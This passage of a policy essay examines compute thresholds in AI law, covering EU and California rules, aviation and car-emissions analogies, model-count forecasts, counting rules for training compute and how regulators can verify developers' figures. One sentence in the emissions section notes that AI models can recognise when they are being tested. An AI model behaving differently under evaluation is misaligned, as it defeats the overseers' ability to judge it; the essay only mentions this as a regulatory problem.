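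Ord explains why adding inference to the threshold would be awkward. A model's training compute is fixed and known to the developer before release, but inference depends on the user, so the same model could be above the threshold for a customer who spends $100 on a question and below it for one who spends a cent. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, for example 10^24, for models whose later training enables them to benefit from a lot of inference. That keeps the duty with the developer, but it adds a second number and creates disputes about which models qualify.

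Regulators could instead place duties on the companies that run models for others. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that some commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it. Monitoring individual questions also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. These duties would largely not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

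### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose moving the threshold from models to their developers. Their illustrative text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models they build, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often.

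Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI regulation with American financial regulation, where many duties depend on the size of the institution. A drug company's pill stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the pill. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, which gives regulators a reason to supervise the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

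Rules that apply to the company cover several dangers that a threshold for individual models can miss. A developer might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, into a single powerful system. Regulators would also not need to decide when an update counts as a new model, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on any important new capability, whichever model it appeared in.

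The dollar figure covers only research on models meant to reason or adapt at least about as well as typical humans, so someone still has to judge what each project aims for. Accountants would then have to divide spending on salaries and computers between that research and everything else. Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, any attempt to do this would be obvious. That seems right about subsidiaries, but less so about a company that quietly relabels research to keep it out of the total.

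The harder objection is that a company spending far less than $1 billion might produce a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on general measures of company size for this reason, and give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. A test of head count or total revenue could also wrongly cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying AI out. A test of AI spending avoids that problem but could still miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the frontier companies, they have no very good answer for the rest.

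### Why California combined compute with revenue

California first tried to deal with falling computing prices by adding a cost test. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The second condition would have kept the law from spreading to small developers as computing got cheaper. Heim and Koessler report that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.1 years. They estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and about twice as many two years later. The effective compute threshold would therefore have risen over time, even though lower prices don't make a training run of a given size less dangerous.

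Cost is also usually easier to dispute than revenue. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some accounting choices would let developers leave out substantial parts of the development process.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he questioned whether the law should rely on cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The expert report he requested advised against using training compute alone and suggested it might work best as a first filter. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and replaced the cost test with a revenue test.

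The wording of SB 53, quoted earlier, suggests that compute is meant to identify models that may be dangerous, and revenue to identify companies that can afford heavier duties. This division partly answers the objections to each measure. A supermarket chain with enormous sales stays outside the law unless it trains a frontier model, and a small developer that does train one takes on only the lighter duties. SB 53 also requires less than SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care against critical harms, so a crude measure is better suited to SB 53.

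Suppose computing becomes cheap enough for two companies each to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million. One company has $100 million in yearly revenue and the other has $2 billion. SB 1047 would have covered neither company, because each spent less than $100 million on training. SB 53 covers both, but places heavier duties on the company with more revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a similar hybrid, in which training a single large model brings the whole company under regulation, and thought it could be a sensible step towards a rule based on the company alone. A threshold for AI research spending would also cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which California's revenue test leaves in the lighter tier. However, the state would have to check a figure that companies don't normally report the way they report sales.

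## Setting the value

American safety rules for airliners require any failure that could destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. Regulators derived the number from the phrase in steps that anyone can check, which makes it a useful comparison for the thresholds in AI law.

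### How aviation reached one in a billion

Engineers once judged most designs by tests and experience. By 1982, when the FAA issued *AC 25.1309-1*, aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers found it hard to judge the effects of some failures this way. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the numeric threshold back to British regulators, who needed safety targets for Concorde in the 1960s.

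| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 10^-6 per flight hour, or one in a million hours | The accident rate as regulators saw it, to the nearest power of ten |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | 10% | A rough estimate |
| Target for all catastrophic system failures together | 10^-7 | 10^-6 × 0.1 |
| Number of possible catastrophic failures | 100 | An assumption, because analysing every failure together was impractical |
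| Target for each failure | 10^-9 | 10^-7 ÷ 100, an equal share for each |

Only the first figure describes how often aircraft crashed, and sources differ on it. The aviation magazine Vertical starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, but regulators wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones, so they set the target at one per ten million. The threshold therefore came out at the same 10^-9, although the starting accident rate was four times as high.

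The last two steps are conventions. If an aircraft had 200 possible catastrophic failures, each just meeting the target, the combined risk would be twice what the regulators intended. An aircraft type can also meet the "one in a billion" limit and still crash because of a system failure. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. Any single failure at the limit would probably never happen, since the expected number is 0.09, but a hundred different possible failures at the limit would together cause about nine accidents.

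The FAA treats 10^-9 as approximate. It can accept a calculated probability up to three times higher as "on the order of" 10^-9. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe, which is better evidence than the original derivation. However, the FAA attributes this safety record to the values combined with other rules, so the record doesn't show that 10^-9 would have worked alone.

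The most important of these other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer can't normally excuse a design that depends on one part by calculating that the part will almost never break. The FAA also doesn't accept a calculated probability of 10^-9 as sufficient proof if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Someone has to judge how bad each failure would be before applying the number. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than once in a billion hours (the 10^-9 target). A "major" failure, which would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work, may happen about once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times as often.

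Boeing got that decision wrong on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor, which also set off several other cockpit alerts. After faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

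Because the software was classified as "major", it did not have to meet the 10^-9 target or the rule against single failures, so a stricter number for catastrophic failures would have made no difference. Congress responded in 2020 by directing the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the 2024 guidance implements this.

### Where the AI numbers came from

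Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU's AI Act contains a calculation like the one for Concorde. Regulators in the 1960s could count crashes, but those in 2023 had no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how risk rises with training compute. The thresholds make more sense as decisions about which models to cover.

When President Biden signed the order in October 2023, the largest known model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the order's threshold of 10^26 was almost five times as high. Heim and Koessler conclude that the order's thresholds were meant for future models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked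 the order.

The European threshold, in contrast, covered existing models from the start. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the month Google announced Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was also above the threshold, and Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection, was at it, with a reported 10^25. Mistral Large, a French model released two months later, was slightly above it, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25.

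According to Heim and Koessler, a regulator who chose 10^25 at the time should have concluded that models like GPT-4 needed oversight, whereas one who chose 10^26 should have concluded that no existing model had worrying abilities. Neither conclusion requires a numerical estimate of risk, and Heim and Koessler say the risk at any level of compute is very uncertain. They thought models of GPT-4's size might show warning signs of some dangerous abilities, which supports examining such models but doesn't show why the threshold should be 10^25 rather than, say, 2 × 10^25.

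The evidence was even weaker for the order's separate 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Specialised biology tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, which is a reason for some lower threshold. But Heim and Koessler found little research on whether more compute makes these tools more capable, and were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such tools at all.

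In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 operations covered only future models, but by the time California adopted it in September 2025, it covered several existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. California's threshold was therefore about a fifth of the largest known model's training compute, as the European threshold had been when negotiators agreed on it.

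California's law doesn't explain how it arrived at its $500 million revenue test either. It says the aim is to identify "well-resourced" developers, but not how much money a company needs to count as one. Since the test is meant to identify developers that can afford the heavier duties, it should be justified by the cost of compliance rather than the danger of a model. Suppose those duties cost $5 million a year and legislators think they should take no more than 1% of revenue. The threshold would then be $5 million ÷ 0.01, or $500 million. If the duties cost only $1 million, the same reasoning would give $100 million. These costs are invented, but if a legislature published real ones, critics could challenge a particular step instead of just calling the threshold too high or too low.

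Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for Governor Newsom, similarly recommend stating the desired policy outcome clearly and using it to design the threshold.

### Two kinds of error

A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. Suppose developers release the ten models below, three of which are dangerous.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? |
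|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| B | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| C | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| D | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| E | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| F | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| G | 6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| H | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| I | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| J | 4 × 10^26 | Yes |

The costs are the same as in the earlier invented example. Missing a dangerous model leads to 1 billion in harm, imposing duties on a harmless model costs 2 million, and banning a harmless model costs 500 million.

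| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Total cost with duties | Total cost with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 0 | 6 | 12 million | 3 billion |
| 10^25 | 1 | 5 | 1.01 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 1.004 billion | 2 billion |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1 | 2.002 billion | 2.5 billion |
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 billion | 3 billion |

If models above the threshold face only duties, the lowest threshold is by far the best, even though it covers six harmless models. If those models are banned, 5 × 10^25 is the best threshold, and a ban at 10^25 is worse than having no threshold.

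Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 exempts three harmless models and misses no additional dangerous ones, so the higher value is better under both sets of costs. Lawmakers who consider only powers of ten would overlook 5 × 10^25.

In practice nobody knows beforehand which models are dangerous, or there would be no need for a proxy. Lawmakers have at best a probability, *p*, that a model of a given size is dangerous. If *H* is the harm from missing a dangerous model and *C* is the cost of wrongly covering a harmless one, covering the model is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

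*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

With the costs above, duties are worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 2 ÷ 1,002, or about one in 500. A ban is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 500 ÷ 1,500, or one in three. If larger models are more likely to be dangerous, the threshold for each rule should be the amount of compute at which the chance of danger first reaches that rule's figure. In 2023, reasonable people could have believed that a model as large as GPT-4 had a one in 500 chance of being dangerous, but few would have put the chance at one in three.

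Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest that regulators could allow for this with a roughly tenfold safety buffer. If the smallest models that look dangerous today were trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 10^25, because later techniques may give a model trained with that much compute the same abilities. The lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models, but it also catches more harmless ones and adds to the regulator's work.

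### How many models each threshold will catch

A regulator can be much smaller if the threshold covers five models rather than 200. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are widely used, highly cited, expensive to train, or otherwise significant.

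Kumar and Manning's forecast starts with the total computing that AI will use. Historical data suggested that this grows by a factor of 6.3 a year, while a separate analysis suggested 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which results in a factor of about 4.1. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. The largest model's share had varied widely from year to year, so they drew it at random from a range of 5% to 50%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median result,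 with the range that contained 90% of results in brackets.

| End of year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

At the end of 2023, the 10^25 threshold covered four models, all of them leading ones. Under the median forecast, it will cover more than forty times as many within five years, and the number added each year will rise.

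Kumar and Manning checked their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within their 90% ranges. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they built the model using data from those years. A better test is to compare the forecast with counts made after it was published.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models estimated to be at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two such models a month in 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, the same as Kumar and Manning's median.

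The count is uncertain. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, though it thought they were probably below 10^25. It had to estimate many models' compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. The start-up Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it at 8.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Epoch AI lists it at 10^25 anyway, because it outperformed Inflection-2, which used 10^25. A regulator that can demand developers' records doesn't need such estimates, but anyone planning a regulator's budget from public data has to rely on them.

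Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a separate forecast from investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year. It predicts around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median forecast passes 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors in it. The hardware trend behind them has continued, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

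The number of models that any one law covers will differ from these totals. Some Chinese models are never offered in Europe, and the European rules may not apply to video generators, which Epoch AI includes. But both forecasts leave out less prominent models, as well as modified versions that a regulator might count separately. Leaving out less prominent models matters more as a threshold falls further behind the largest models, because fewer of the models just above the threshold are notable enough for the database.

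### Fixed and relative thresholds

Lawmakers can let a threshold rise automatically by defining it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator looks up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as many operations. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If someone then trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the next threshold would be 2 × 10^26.

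A relative threshold would keep the number of new models covered each year roughly constant. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. Their totals for fixed thresholds are cumulative. In 2028 alone, the median total rises by 48 models for a threshold of 10^25 and by 34 for 10^26, so a relative threshold would cover fewer than half as many new models that year.

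A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, which amounts to a tenfold increase about every 17 months.

However, a dangerous model doesn't become safe because someone trains a larger one. Suppose models trained with 10^26 operations can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Once the largest model passes 10^27, a relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute stops covering new models at 10^26, although they can still give the same help. A relative threshold suits dangers that are worrying because they are new and poorly understood, while a fixed threshold suits abilities that remain dangerous however common they become. Even a fixed threshold may miss smaller models that gain such an ability through better training methods.

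A relative threshold also makes planning harder, because a developer can't know before training starts how large its rivals' models will be by the time it finishes. With a fixed threshold, it can check in advance whether an expected 8 × 10^25 operations would exceed the limit. A single company could even release competitors from regulation by training a much larger model. If the largest model had used 5 × 10^26 operations and one developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and new models between those values would no longer be covered.

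Someone also has to know how large the largest model is. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If growth had continued at five times a year, the record would have reached about 5 × 10^27 floating-point operations by December 2026. Growth may have slowed, but companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI could give no compute figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator could require companies to report their figures confidentially, but publishing the resulting threshold would reveal the size of the largest model.

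Ranking models avoids the problem of one very large model moving the threshold for everyone. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when released. Someone still has to choose the number, and an earlier version of Epoch AI's definition used the top five. A law based on this ranking would cover the leading models even if all of them were harmless, and it would exempt a dangerous model that ranked eleventh.

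Lawmakers could combine the two approaches, using a relative threshold for reports and tests of the newest models and a fixed one for safeguards against a specific known danger. Developers would have to check two numbers, but each could be set for a single purpose.

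## Writing the counting rule

Two laws can both set a threshold of 10^25 operations and still cover different models if they count different operations. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them on any one piece of text, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion pieces. Counting every parameter puts the training at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold, while counting only the parameters in use puts it at 6 × 10^24, below the European one.

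### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can work out the total from the model or from the hardware. The model-based method needs only the number of parameters and the amount of text, which developers measure in *tokens*, meaning words or pieces of words. To predict one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes six in all:

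training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

Even the factor of six depends on how operations are counted. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that step as two operations because chipmakers' speed figures usually do. A law that counted it as one would halve every total.

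The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with text length, but this rarely matters much. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25, while a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

The hardware-based method multiplies four figures:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

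Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run for 65 days (about 5.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Utilisation is hard to predict, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Suppose a developer plans to run 4,000 of these chips for 70 days. At 38% utilisation they would perform 9.2 × 10^24 operations, and the model would stay below the European threshold. At 43% they would perform 1.04 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

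The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. One of their examples shows how much utilisation can matter. For a language model with a billion parameters, the Commission multiplied 370,000 chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the model-based formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. Either the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or many of the chip-hours went on work that the formula leaves out.

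The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer honestly believes it is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Under the guidelines, developers compare their estimate with the threshold, and those whose estimate is below it must keep monitoring their totals. A stricter rule would compare the top of the range, so any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 would require notification. Developers would have a reason to measure more carefully, because cutting the margin to 10% would raise the cutoff to about 9.1 × 10^24.

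### Which operations count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute and says published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The European and Californian rules count more than that. The European Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

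| Choice | Commission guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and experiments | Leave out if they only taught the staff something | No specific rule |
| Synthetic data | Count the work of generating it, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | No specific rule |
| Later fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, but leave out training a separate model to score the results | Count |
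| Merged models | Count the training of the weights that go into the merger | No specific rule, though a merger may be a "material modification" |
| Models that use only some parameters at a time | Count the operations performed, so only the active parameters | No specific rule, but the total covers computing power used |
| Larger model used for distillation | Leave out its training | No specific rule |

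Suppose a developer abandons a run after 3 × 10^25 operations and then trains a model successfully with 8 × 10^25. Counting both would put the model above 10^26, but the abandoned run contributed nothing to it and should be left out. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also advises leaving out discarded versions. If the developer instead resumes from a saved copy of the abandoned run, the earlier operations should count because they helped shape the finished model.

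*Synthetic data* is material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the computation for all 100, since the developer needed them all to find those ten. A model with 200 billion parameters performs about 4 × 10^24 operations to write 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. Adding this to a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25. But if the data are publicly accessible, the Commission leaves out the 4 × 10^24, and the model being trained falls below the threshold. The Commission excludes such data because they may be indistinguishable from other public text. That makes sense for data somebody else put online, but the exemption also seems to cover data that the developer publishes itself.

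In reinforcement learning, the model typically makes many attempts at a problem before the software adjusts its parameters. A rule that counted only the adjustments would miss the compute used for the attempts. The Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule is broad enough to cover both attempts and adjustments, and it counts the compute used to generate rejected synthetic data for a similar reason. Counting the attempts matters more as training after pretraining grows. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pretraining.

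The hardware-based method captures all of this automatically, because it measures what the chips did. For the same reason, it can't easily separate work that counts from work that doesn't when both run on the same chips. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against excluding particular techniques. The Commission excluded several anyway, including safety tests and calculations that a developer repeats to save memory. If a developer repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the hardware-based method would give a total a third higher than the Commission's.

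Developers can also merge finished models into one. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the largest of the original models, so in their example of ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, the total is 10^25. They admitted that developers might use merging to hide computation. The Commission's wording suggests adding the models' totals, which gives 10^26. Adding prevents developers from hiding computation this way but can overcount models with a common origin. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, makes ten versions of it by spending 10^23 on fine-tuning each, and merges them. Adding the ten totals gives 9.1 × 10^25, although all the training together took only 10^25. A drafter should specify that shared training counts only once.

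For the trillion-parameter model at the start of this section, Erben et al. and Epoch AI would both count only the active parameters, which gives 6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission recommends its "6 ×" formula only for some models that use all their parameters. For other models, it counts the operations in each training step, which gives the same total here.

### General-purpose models and modified models

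The AI Act also places lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on developers of "general-purpose" models that pose no systemic risk. The European Commission turns this standard into a numeric threshold. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Toward this threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters.

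The Commission derived the 10^23 figure from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. It estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had earlier proposed a different figure, but changed it after deciding that some of its original examples, small models from academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.

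The Commission calls 10^23 operations an "indicative" criterion because it can be wrong either way. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but isn't general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Most developers can use the number to classify their models quickly, and the standard still applies in unusual cases.

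A separate threshold applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^24. A company that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^23 operations has no new duties as a developer, while one that uses 2.5 × 10^24 does, although its documentation need only cover the modification. If the original posed systemic risk, the more heavily modifying company also has to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

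The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of additional text takes more computation on a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than that would have counted as a separate model, whatever its original size.

Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. For the model in the example, the limit would fall from 2 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, so a modifier has a strong reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

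The one-third rule can also conflict with the main threshold. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model that took 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. But the company used less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't become the model's provider under the indicative rule. The original developer didn't make the change, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission. A drafter could avoid this gap by also making a company responsible whenever its changes take a model across the threshold.

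### How cars passed the test

European carmakers had decades to learn a fixed measurement rule. Laboratories ran cars on rollers through a prescribed sequence of speeds to measure their carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, and governments used the results for taxes and later for limits on each manufacturer's average emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from about a million cars. It found that in 2001 new cars emitted about 9% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory, and in 2015 about 42% more.

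Over the same period, the official average CO2 emissions of new cars in the EU fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120, or by 29%. Adding the ICCT's gap gives on-road averages of about 185 and 170, a fall of only 8%.

Much of the gap came from choices the rules allowed. The test cycle involved gentle acceleration and no air conditioning. Carmakers could start with a fully charged battery, choose favourable tyres and declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one. Each choice made a small difference, but together they made the official figure a poor guide to fuel use.

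Volkswagen used software to pass laboratory tests for another pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit, although the same models had passed in the laboratory. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls during tests and reduced them on the road, where emissions were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

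A carmaker that chose favourable tyres followed the test procedure but got a misleading result. Volkswagen's software changed how the car worked when it detected a test, which the law prohibited. Better enforcement would have caught Volkswagen, but it would have done little about the CO2 gap, which regulators had to close by rewriting the procedure. The boundary between exploiting a procedure and breaking the law isn't always clear. Other manufacturers reduced exhaust cleaning in cool weather and claimed an exemption for protecting the engine. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that exemption very narrowly in 2022.

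The same distinction applies to compute. A developer that publishes its synthetic data can leave the compute used to generate it out of the total and still follow the Commission's rule, even if the result is misleading. Deleting a month of reinforcement learning from the records is cheating. AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for capability triggers but doesn't affect a count of operations.

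From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides as well as the laboratory test. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later tightened the allowance. Diesel cars approved under the new test have since had much lower emissions in roadside measurements than earlier ones. Official CO2 figures still come from a laboratory test, though a more realistic one than before. The ICCT found that the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions for new combustion-engine cars in Germany grew again under the new procedure, from about 8% in 2018 to about 14% in 2022.

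### Who can check a developer's count

Checking a compute figure means checking records, because a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars is too expensive to repeat. By contrast, anyone can hire a car and measure its emissions again, which is how researchers caught Volkswagen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical means of verifying what AI developers reported.

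The European Commission is best placed to check the records. A developer's notification must include its estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer reached it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also keep documentation on the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use, and provide it on request. That should be enough to compare the two estimation methods, which Erben and colleagues recommend requiring from every developer. They found that the two usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two.

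Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations for a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, but its records show 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days. The figures match only if utilisation was 23%. That is possible, but at a more typical 40% the chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the Commission should ask for the utilisation logs. Without them, the Commission can't detect even a large understatement from chip-hours, because a developer that achieved 60% could claim 20% and report a third of its true total.

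Cloud companies' billing records offer another check, but they don't cover developers that own their data centres, and each company's records show only what a customer runs with that company. Erben and colleagues also found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain this information. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

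Outsiders without access to records can look for a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road, but it is much less precise, as Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores showed. Unusually good performance could also come from a better training method rather than a false report. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, since employees may know about a training run that the company didn't report.

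California has recognised the problem but not solved it. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that when the state reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider the "external verifiability" of deciding who is covered.

Chips could eventually count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they are meant for debugging and aren't secure against tampering by the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

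## Detecting and limiting gaming

Even with an accurate count, a developer can plan a training run that ends just below the threshold. Two well-known laws about this kind of behaviour date from the 1970s, and both come from outside the study of technology.

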